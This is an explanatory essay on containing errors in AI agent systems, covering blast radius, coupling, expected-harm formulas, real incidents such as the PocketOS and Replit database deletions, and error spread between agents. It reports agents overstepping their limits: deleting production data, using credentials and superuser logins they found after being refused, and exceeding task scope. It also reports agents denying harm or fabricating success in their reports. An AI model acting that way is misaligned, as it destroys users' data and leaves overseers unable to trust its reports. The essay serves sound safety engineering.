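# Designing AI systems so that errors stay local and observable

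## What makes an error local and what makes it observable

An error in an AI system is local when it does little damage beyond the case the system was working on. It is observable when a person or a program detects it soon enough to act. Engineers who design for these properties assume that the AI model will sometimes be wrong, and they work on everything around it: what the model may access or change, which program carries out its decisions, who checks them, how long an action waits before it takes effect, and what the logs record. Nuclear engineers, railway operators and banks were building systems out of parts that fail long before AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

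Designs that keep errors local and observable assume that errors will happen, because nobody can yet rule them out. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. For AI, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will consistently complete its tasks or answer correctly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by leading researchers and policy advisers. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating a model as an unreliable component that may be wrong in any single prediction.

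A high average score doesn't show that errors will stay local and observable, because a model's mistakes tend to cluster. The chapter describes a hypothetical obstacle detector on a driverless train that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently misses wheelchair users. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) likewise argue that average benchmark accuracy measures capability but doesn't establish reliability. They want failures to stay detectable, limited in severity and recoverable.

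The errors discussed here are accidents, in which a component performs its task incorrectly. A model that deliberately evades oversight requires different defences.

### Answers and actions

A chatbot's wrong answer causes harm only after somebody reads it, believes it and acts on it, and the error can stop at any of those points. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) contrast AI agents with the models that banks use. A credit model likewise outputs only a number, such as the chance that a borrower defaults, and some time and review usually separate a wrong number from a loss. An agent outputs an action, which takes effect directly. They argue that the severity of an agent's error should be measured by how far the action reaches and whether anyone can reverse it.

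Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code, calling outside software or messaging other agents. With tools, a model can act without a person reading its output first. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the safety report's chairs, as saying that with chatbots "the human is in the loop", whereas agents can work on a problem "for hours, days".

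A spam filter deletes an email without asking, a train's detector can alert the operator to an obstacle and ask for confirmation before departure, and Gmail only suggests a reply. *Planning for Mistakes* orders such designs by how forceful they are. More forceful designs reach the goal more directly, but their mistakes also take effect more directly. Human review doesn't catch every error either. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it, although no single part appears to have failed.

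Most agent actions today are low-risk. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from its customers' traffic and had its own model classify them. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The method classifies each call in isolation, so it cannot detect harm that builds up over many small actions.

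### A refund agent, and the terms

In a hypothetical online shop, an AI agent decides refund claims. The agent reads the customer's message and the shop's returns policy, then approves or refuses the claim, and the shop pays as soon as the agent approves. The agent decides 1,000 claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong. Each wrong decision costs the shop $200, for a total of $2,000 a day.

In the table, the terms down to "shared error" describe how errors arise, spread and hide. The rest are measures against them.

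| Term | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic component | A part of a system, such as a language model, whose output is right only with some probability and can differ on the same input | The agent approves a claim on one run and refuses the identical claim on the next |
| Operational authority | The power to change something outside the model | The agent's approval moves money out of the shop's account |
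| Blast radius | Everything that one wrong action can damage | $200 for a wrong refund; every customer record for a wrong "delete" on the database |
| Coupling | How directly and how fast a fault in one part changes what other parts do | The bank pays within a second of approval (tight), or the shop sends payments each evening (looser) |
| Compound failure | A failure in which one error removes, misleads or triggers other parts, so that the damage exceeds what the first error could do alone | A wrong refund marks a coat as returned, the stock program counts it, and the shop sells a coat it does not have |
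| Detection time | The time from a wrong action until someone, or some program, knows of it | The agent errs on Monday and the bookkeeper notices on Saturday: five days |
| Silent failure | A wrong result that looks like a normal one and raises no alarm | In the ledger, a wrong refund looks exactly like a right one |
| Shared error | A mistake that two supposedly independent components make on the same case | A second model checks the refund and misreads the same sentence of the policy |
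| Scope reduction | Giving a component fewer tasks, tools, permissions or resources, so that its errors reach less | The agent can issue refunds but cannot change prices or delete records |
| Execution gate | A separate program that receives a proposed action and decides whether it runs | A program rejects any refund larger than the original order |
| Human arbitration | A person decides whether a proposed or disputed action goes ahead | A clerk rules on claims where the agent and the fraud filter disagree |
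| Holding period | A fixed wait between the decision to act and the moment the action takes effect, during which someone can cancel it | Each refund waits 24 hours before the bank receives the order to pay |
| Compensating action | A later action that offsets an earlier one that nobody can undo | The shop cannot recall a payment, so it bills the customer for the same amount |

Silent failures matter because ordinary monitoring is designed to detect breakdowns, such as a server that crashes and stops responding. Sardana (2026) points out in *Mission-Critical AI* that a model can keep running while becoming progressively wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such errors spread when one agent passes a wrong output to another, which accepts it as valid input. The chain continues silently, and the consequences often grow at each step. Agents that run on the same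 model tend to share blind spots, which makes the second agent less likely to correct the first.

### Complexity and coupling

Whether an error stays local depends on more than the part that made it. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed there. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. In a 2001 encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow writes that the plant could easily have handled any one of these failures if it had happened alone. But they interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. The operators received correct but misleading indications and followed their training, which made the situation worse, and over half of the core melted.

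Perrow traced such accidents to two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other outside the normal sequence of work, whether or not the designers intended it. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of Perrow's book, counts a system as complex when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. Tight coupling means there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", in the book's words, reproduced in *When Accidents Are Normal*. Perrow's *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) explains that in a "normal accident", complexity makes two or more failures interact unexpectedly and tight coupling makes them cascade, although everyone is trying hard to play safe.

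Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, so engineers who understand a failure still cannot isolate it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher, and the dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

Loose coupling mostly gives people time and alternatives. *Accidents, Normal* describes a loosely coupled system as one that tolerates delays, can change the order of its steps, has other ways to reach its goal and keeps some slack in supplies and staff. People can also improvise with whatever buffers and substitutes are available, while a tightly coupled system has only the buffers its designers built in. If the shop's payments leave within a second of approval, only the safeguards it set up in advance can protect it. If approvals sit in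 a queue until evening, a clerk who notices forty unusual refunds can pull them out, even without a written procedure. Perrow's larger remedy is to divide a system into modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the next.

SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) describes a hypothetical failure among AI agents that is neither local nor observable. A company's database slows down at night, and one agent doubles the database's capacity. A second agent, assigned to save money, mistakes the new capacity for waste and starts merging databases, while a third reroutes traffic through the same layer. Two minutes later the database layer is down, and no agent's log shows an error. Each agent reacted to side effects of the others' work, and nothing made any of them wait.

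Perrow himself set some of the limits on his theory. Accidents from interacting failures are rare, and he thought plain component failures were far more common. He blamed Chernobyl and Fukushima on management. A refund agent's misreading of a policy is also a component failure. Coupling affects how much damage the misreading does, but complexity hardly matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular AI deployment has to show the actual interactions. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a reply from MIT's system-safety researchers, calls the theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about whether engineers can deal with complexity. That dispute is over whether such accidents are inevitable, and a designer can prefer the evening queue without taking a side.

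### The expected harm of one action

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the fraction of the money they would then lose, and the amount outstanding at that moment. Nagaraj and Lee carry this structure over to agents:

> expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The probability grows with the number of steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If each step carries a risk h, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. At 1% per step that gives 9.6% over ten steps and 18.2% over twenty. (Nagaraj and Lee describe this growth as faster than linear. It is in fact slightly slower.)

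Severity is the magnitude of the harm times the share that is not recovered. The recovered share is the probability of detecting the error in time multiplied by the probability of repairing it once detected. Blast radius is what the action can reach, measured in records, accounts, systems or dollars. It includes anything reachable through permissions that the agent holds but normally doesn't use, because a failure can involve those permissions too.

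For one refund decision, the probability of an error is 1%, the blast radius is $200, and severity is 1 if the shop never gets any of the money back. Expected harm is then $2 per decision, or $2,000 a day for 1,000 decisions. If the shop detected 80% of its wrong refunds in time and recovered half of those, severity would fall to 0.6 and expected daily harm to $1,200.

Multiplying the averages of the three factors is only safe when the factors vary independently, and often they do not. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, a single attack makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from detection and widens their reach, and the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. An accident could plausibly do the same, such as a faulty software update that causes the agent to make mistakes and also breaks its log. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are illustrative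 and that estimating the factors for real deployments is an open problem.

### The damage from a repeated error

Software makes the same mistake again and again until something stops it. For that case a second formula is more useful:

> damage = wrong actions per day × cost of each × (days to detect + days to stop)

The formula has a close precedent in the work of Google's reliability engineers. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown ranks the risks to an online service by adding the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it, then multiplying by the number of failures a year and the share of users they affect. Detection ends when the problem reaches a person or system that can fix it. In *Are your SLOs realistic?*, Sachto (2022) treats detection time, repair time, frequency and impact as separate things to improve, and notes that delays in monitoring add to detection time. If a log takes five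 minutes to process, every alert that depends on it comes five minutes late. She also advises stopping the harm before looking for its root cause, which is why the formula uses "days to stop" rather than "days to repair". The shop can switch its agent off long before anyone knows why it went wrong.

Now suppose the agent misreads one clause of the returns policy and gets 100 refunds a day wrong on top of the usual ten. Someone notices after five days and immediately switches the agent off. The extra loss is 100 × $200 × 5, or $100,000.

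| Change to the case | Extra loss from the misreading |
|---|---|
| None | $100,000 |
| The shop notices after one day | $20,000 |
| The shop notices after five days but needs two more to stop the agent | $140,000 |
| A limit lets through only 25 of the 100 wrong refunds each day | $25,000 |
| The same limit, and the shop notices after one day | $5,000 |
| The agent's ordinary error rate halves, from 1% to 0.5% | $100,000 |

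A more accurate model might misread policies less often, but once a misreading begins, the damage depends on how many refunds it affects and how long it lasts. It would be hard to notice in the annual accuracy figure, which 500 extra mistakes among 365,000 decisions would lower only from 99% to 98.86%.

Average accuracy still matters for the ordinary errors, which cost the shop $730,000 a year, more than seven such misreadings would. But that cost is steady, so the shop can plan for it. Nagaraj and Lee likewise separate expected harm, which an organisation can budget for, from unexpected harm far out in the tail, which its containment measures have to cover. The $100,000 loss is of the second kind, and the formula doesn't limit how long the misreading lasts. If it ran for ninety days instead of five before anyone noticed, it would cost $1.8 million.

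## How one model with full authority turns a small mistake into a large failure

When the shop's refund agent misread the returns policy, it paid mistaken refunds immediately, because its approval released the money. Most organisations divide an action like this among several people. One employee requests a payment, another approves it, and someone else checks the bank statement against the books. An agent with enough access can do all of this alone.

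### The jobs inside one action

An action such as a refund consists of seven jobs. Suppose one agent does all seven and overlooks a sentence in the refund policy that excludes sale items.

| Job | In the shop | What the agent does after the oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read the claim and the returns policy | Misses the sentence about sale items |
| Diagnose | Work out whether the claim is valid | Concludes that a sale coat qualifies |
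| Choose | Pick a remedy | Picks a full refund, which fits the diagnosis |
| Authorize | Rule on whether the remedy may go ahead | Approves it, for the reasons that led to the choice |
| Execute | Order the payment | Sends $200 |
| Check | Compare the result with what should have happened | Confirms that the customer received $200 |
| Report | Record what happened and why | Writes "valid return, refunded" in the ledger |

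Only the first row contains a new mistake. The agent does the other six jobs consistently with that mistake, so nothing looks wrong later. A clerk who authorized refunds might know the rule about sale items and catch the mistake, but only by looking at the order and the policy. A clerk who saw only the agent's summary, "valid return", would approve the refund for the same wrong reason.

An agent could also look again before it acts, but experiments suggest that this would often fail. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 publicly reported agent incidents offline. Nearly every rebuild had a control version that lacked only the cause blamed in the report. One rebuild is based on a July 2025 incident in which the coding company Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database. The project's software tests run on the live database in the rebuild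 and on a temporary one in the control. Across all the rebuilds, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the blamed cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent.

The researchers then returned 208 harmful sessions to the first harmful step and had the same model choose again five times. In at least 160 of them, the model repeated the harmful step in three or more of the five tries. Only 14 counted as rare slips. In 64 of a separate set of 164 harmful transcripts, the agent had read tool output that showed the hazard but did not name the hazard in its own text before acting. Choosing again is not the same as checking, but a model that repeatedly chooses a harmful step is a poor candidate to review it. The model's closing report may also be wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

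Wang and colleagues used AI agents to build their experiments, but no agent checked its own work. A model from a different company reviewed each rebuild, and ordinary code inspected the final files and records to determine whether harm had occurred.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On April 24, 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent deleted the production database in nine seconds.

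There are two first-hand accounts. Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, the company that hosted the database. Together, the accounts describe a chain of six links.

| Link | What happened | A design choice that would have stopped the chain |
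|---|---|---|
| Credential mismatch | The agent met a login credential in staging that did not match | A failed login ends the task, and a person takes over |
| Guess | The agent settled on deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) as the fix | A program looks up which environment uses the volume and blocks the deletion if it is production |
| Token | The agent found an API token, a key that lets a program give Railway commands, in an unrelated file | No production credentials in any file the agent can read |
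| Rights | PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions across the account | A token that works only for domains |
| Immediate deletion | One command deleted the volume, with no confirmation | A wait, or a confirmation that the agent cannot give itself |
| Backups | The volume's backups vanished from view along with it | Backups that deleting the volume does not affect |

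The first three links were the agent's work. People had set up the other three beforehand, when they created the token and designed the API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. Nobody decided whether to allow the deletion. Railway's API verified the token, which the agent had obtained on its own initiative, and ran the command, so possession of the token counted as authorization. An outside analysis, *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), likewise describes a layered failure, in which the agent could reach a token with broad permissions and a single failure could destroy both the live data and the backups.

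The evidence for the guess is weaker than for the other links. It comes from an explanation the agent wrote afterwards, at Crane's request, saying that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but Wang and colleagues disregard such explanations in their experiments because agents misreport their own actions. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), which draws on an interview with Crane, does report one detail that fits the guess. The volume had the same name in staging and in production.

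Written rules didn't stop the sequence of errors either. Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, and the agent's explanation quoted a rule against running destructive commands the user hadn't requested. The experiments had similar results. On rebuilds that had proved especially likely to go wrong, Wang and colleagues repeated the relevant rule in the user's own message, and the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. Crane concludes that such rules are advisory and that the systems the agent acts on have to enforce them.

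The founder and the host disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him how much the token could do when he created it. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or one environment within it, but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. Both can be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit only where a token works. By his account, users can grant particular permissions only through a separate login method for third-party apps. A token confined to PocketOS's production environment might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume.

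They also disagree about the backups. Crane says they were stored in the same volume and were deleted with it, and Railway's documentation supported him: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the interface, and that Railway separately keeps off-site copies for disasters. Both say the deletion was immediate. Railway's dashboard already delayed the same action by 48 hours, and the company has since extended that delay to the API.

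Quick detection made little difference because a single command had already done the damage. Crane was watching the agent work and publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Thirty hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while renters arrived to collect their cars. On April 27 he announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

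PocketOS got its data back from Railway's own backups, which the agent could not reach. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, found the same pattern in two other cases. After the Replit deletion, the agent told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored everything. In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database and its automatic snapshots. DataTalks.Club got the data back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

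### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

Customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, track their spending with a service called Cost Explorer. In mid-December 2025 it failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Amazon and the Financial Times, which first reported the failure the following February, give different causes.

Four people told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing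 system* gives the fullest summary of both sides.

Amazon's published rebuttal attributes the interruption to "user error", a misconfigured role (the set of permissions an account holds), and argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same thing. It adds that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also told CRN, in *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that Kiro asks for authorization before it acts unless the user configures it otherwise.

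The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon calls the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

Neither account of the December failure is complete. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Amazon's rebuttal doesn't describe what Kiro did with the permissions it had. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the Kiro deletion and couldn't, even after revising the experiment. They attribute such failed replications mostly to reports that describe the harmful command but little of the session that led to it, and they caution that a failed replication doesn't make a report false. So the experiment can't show whether Kiro's judgement was unusually bad.

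Both accounts still trace the failure to authority that the task did not need. Amazon directly blames a role with more permissions than expected. In the newspaper's version, Kiro inherited all its operator's permissions, and the usual second approval was missing. If the role hadn't allowed deletion of the environment, Kiro's attempt would have ended in an error message. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so someone other than the person or agent who wants to act must approve it.

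### Are these ordinary permission mistakes?

Amazon's argument also applies to PocketOS. Railway's API would have deleted the volume for anyone who held that token. Before the incident, a customer, tlonny, asked how to protect backups in a Railway forum post, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. tlonny was afraid of accidentally wiping production while deleting test volumes by hand, with no AI involved. In a later dispute over outages on its shopping site, Amazon described a case where the AI only gave advice. The tool drew a wrong inference from an outdated internal wiki, an engineer followed it, and Amazon's systems let the error have "broader impact than it should have".

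The experiments considerably support the objection. In Wang and colleagues' results, differences between the rebuilt incidents explain 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between the five models explain 2%. But those were all capable models from leading companies, and the choice of model can matter a good deal when some of the candidates are weak. Kaya and colleagues ran six small open-weight models on nine kinds of database, with each database's default permissions. The share of trials that permanently destroyed protected data ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across models and from zero to 15% across databases.

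Neither comparison includes a human or a fixed script doing the same work, so neither shows whether agents make such mistakes more often. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that they do. Wang and colleagues found 77 incidents that involved no attacker in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 13 in all of 2025. But agents also came into much wider use, and nobody knows how many tasks they completed without trouble.

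In the formula for expected harm, permissions mostly determine the blast radius, and backups and delays determine how much of the loss is recoverable. The probability depends partly on who or what holds the permissions. An agent can raise it in ways that older practice didn't have to allow for, most clearly by looking for a way around whatever blocks it.

A conventional script normally stops with an error when its login fails, but PocketOS's agent looked for another credential. Kaya and colleagues observed similar behaviour in agents with deliberately limited database rights. They had planted the login of a superuser, an administrator with unrestricted rights, in one of the application's tables. Qwen3.5-9B used the login in 20 of the 70 trials in which it found it, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 4 of 34. Most of these cases came after the database had refused a request. The behaviour was rare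 overall, at 24 of 4,032 trials, and the researchers counted it only after the experiment. In the one task they had designed to test for it, no agent found the planted login. In 127 of 288 trials, the agents instead tried to guess an administrator's identity, but the database refused every attempt.

Larger models also use access they happen to find. In September 2026 the Australian government began investigating an OpenAI agent that had entered government health portals. When Wang and colleagues recreated the incident, their five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. An agent's operational authority therefore includes every credential it can find, whether or not anyone intended that. A token forgotten in a file was a modest risk when a person had to go looking for it, but the risk is greater when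 an agent can find and use it.

Speed matters too. Scripts are just as fast, but somebody writes their commands in advance, so a colleague can read them before they run. An agent picks its next command during the run, so a person who supervises by watching may have no time to object. Crane saw the deletion happen on his own screen and realised something was wrong when customers began texting him.

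The third addition is loose interpretation of the task. Abdelwahab writes that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from a reading of the task that can drift. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures this with harmless requests that an agent could complete without going beyond what the user had authorized. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports the results of about 7,500 runs over 500 scenarios. The coding agent Claude Code never exceeded the authorized scope when the prompt spelled it out, but took unrequested actions in 17.1% of runs when the researchers deleted that statement. Products that let the agent proceed freely took such actions much more often than one that asks before continuing.

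Drift causes only part of the real damage, however. Of 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue that caused harm in actual use, they attribute 10 to an agent exceeding its task. Another 23 involved the wrong target, such as a production database mistaken for a test one, and 21 involved powerful actions that lacked a limit or a confirmation. In many harmful sessions, the dangerous step was part of the assigned task. Abdelwahab also believes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and make things worse, but Wang and colleagues list that as the main cause in only 2 of 199 incidents.

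In both cases, the damage depended on permissions that no model had created. PocketOS's token was already valid across the account, and AWS's role was too broad. The remedy is therefore largely the one that would protect against a careless employee, as the objection holds. But an agent is more likely than a script to find and use a permission that nobody remembered granting, which weakens the case for treating it like any other tool.

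Excess authority can go unnoticed for a long time because it usually does no harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off their coding agents' requests for approval because the interruptions slowed the work. Their computers also held credentials for production databases. During routine debugging, two of the agents each deleted a table in a production system. The developers had recently created both tables for temporary use and planned to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing and, under its own criteria, had no security incident to investigate.

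## How errors multiply across steps and between agents

An agent that fixes a program or plans a trip takes dozens of steps, and each step builds on the results of earlier ones. When several agents share a job, they also build on each other's results. One mistake can therefore spoil a lot of later work, even if no single action does much damage.

### A chain of steps

The formula for the chance of a harmful action over many steps has a counterpart for success. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p and one wrong step ruins the result, then:

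> chance of success = p^n

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

The last column is ln(0.5) / ln(p), rounded up. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the achievable task about ten times longer, so a small improvement on a one-step test can make a large difference over a long run.

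As Sinha and colleagues state, the formula p^n assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Neither assumption holds for real agents, so p^n is a baseline to compare measurements with.

When a model succeeds much more often than p^n predicts, the formula may still hold, because the model's accuracy per step may be higher than assumed. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls. The model had to carry four large numbers from call to call without error. At 99% accuracy per step, p^n gives a 14% chance of success. With one hosting provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were right, or 62%. The formula also gives 62% if accuracy per step is 99.75%.

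Another 71 runs with that provider produced no answer because they looped, stopped early or were development runs that the researchers aborted. A run that stops without an answer is at least easy to notice. If all 71 count as failures, the success rate is 20%.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning to test whether a model's accuracy stays constant across turns. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This was also true of very large models, which were almost perfect when the history contained no errors.

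Qwen3 models that reason before answering were an exception. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that don't reason first, removing the old answers from the record helped. Telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

This effect changes how many errors follow the first one. It doesn't change p^n, the probability that a run contains no errors. At a constant 1% error rate, a run of 100 steps contains one wrong step on average. If the first error makes others more likely, or if the agent copies it forward, the same run could contain dozens.

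*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gives a simple example of a model copying an error. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records one at a time and numbered each line. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 lines. Serval then replaced one correct number with one that was ten too high, and the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. In another test, irrelevant text before each record caused numbering errors in all 20 runs, and 5,072 of 8,000 lines were misnumbered.

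When an exact reminder of the true count preceded each message, all 20 planted errors disappeared within two steps. The model was small and did not reason before answering, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current leading models. But any system can keep such values in an ordinary program and supply them at each step, so that the model doesn't have to track them.

### Errors that agents repair

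Agents also correct many of their mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step repairs half of its errors before they matter, its effective error rate is 0.5%, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. Repair only works when the agent can still undo the error, as it can with a faulty line of code but not necessarily with a refund.

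Recovering from only some errors seems to help agents little. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. These figures don't prove that recovery caused the success, since an easy task makes both recovery and success more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises this problem about observational studies of agent errors in general.

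Published recovery rates are also hard to compare. *When to Intervene?* counts recovery from each error, even if the run later fails. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a run as recovered only if it solves the task.

Whether an agent corrects an error depends heavily on whether something outside the model reveals it. A failed software test does this, but an agent that misreads a returns policy gets no error message. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that models correcting themselves without any outside signal do not reliably improve their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better self-correction. In one comparison that the survey cites, a model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8%.

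When repair fails, the agent may hide the failure. *Failure as a Process* found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, starting at about the point where recovery became impossible. A designer who counts only reported failures would miss these runs.

### Whether long runs become safer

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failure stays constant for each minute the task would take a human, however long the agent has already worked without a mistake. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues had measured the tasks with 80% success at only a quarter to a sixth of the length of those with 50% success, so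 a constant rate does not fit well.

Later analyses fitted a risk of failure that declines as the task goes on, and Ord accepted that conclusion. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that the data cannot show this, because they mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the runs have a 10% risk of failure at every step and the other half have 0.1%. The average risk is about 5% at the first step. After 20 steps, most of the risky runs have failed, and the average among the remaining runs is about 1.2%, although no run has become safer.

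Mixing tasks or models of very different reliability can also mislead in the other direction. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the risk accelerates over a run, and projects 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 61% per step, although 0.61^8 is only 2%. Mixing could explain this gap, which shows why a pooled average is unreliable as the value of p in p^n. None of these results justifies removing checks late in a run because the early part went well.

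### How an error spreads between agents

If one agent in a team wrongly writes that refunds are allowed on sale items, a second may draft a customer reply on that basis, and a third may cite the reply as evidence. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this with equations like those for the spread of a disease.

Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i holds a particular error after round t. The probability one round later is:

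> s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β × s_j(t))]

The adoption probability β is the chance that an agent adopts the error in one round from a given agent that holds it. The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent holding the error drops it in a round. The first part of the equation covers an agent that already had the error and keeps it, and the second part covers an agent that did not have it and adopts it. The symbol ∏ means multiplying over every agent j whose messages agent i reads, which gives the chance that none of them passes the error on. Subtracting this product from 1 gives the chance that at least one does.

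While few agents hold the error, it grows if:

> β × ρ(A) > δ

Here A is a table of which agent reads which, and its spectral radius ρ(A) is the long-run factor by which the number of routes a message can take grows each round. If five agents all read each other, a message can take 4 routes in one round, 16 in two and 64 in three, so ρ(A) is 4. If four workers exchange messages only with a central agent, the number of routes quadruples every two rounds, so ρ(A) is 2.

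For five agents that all read each other, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. The left side is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, about 59 times the right side. If one agent starts with the error, the equation gives an average of 2.5 agents holding it after one round, 3.9 after two, 4.6 after three and 4.8 after four. Better correction alone could not prevent the early growth, because even if every agent dropped the error after one round (δ = 1), each would have passed it to 1.48 others on average.

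These values come from a very simple experiment in which the researchers planted a random codeword and counted an agent as infected when its output contained the word. β therefore measures how readily agents copy text, and they might copy a false claim more or less often. Each arrangement had five agents, five rounds and 20 trials, and the researchers fitted two unknowns to only four points on each average curve.

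| Who reads whom | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Final share of agents with the codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four workers and a central agent | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |

Small differences between the rows mean little. In the equation, adding links back to a chain can only help an error spread, but the chain with extra links had lower coverage.

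### Why a one-way chain is not safe

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the agent before it. A message can move at most four places before it reaches the end, so ρ is zero. By the growth condition, the error should not grow, but in the experiment it reached 92% of the agents.

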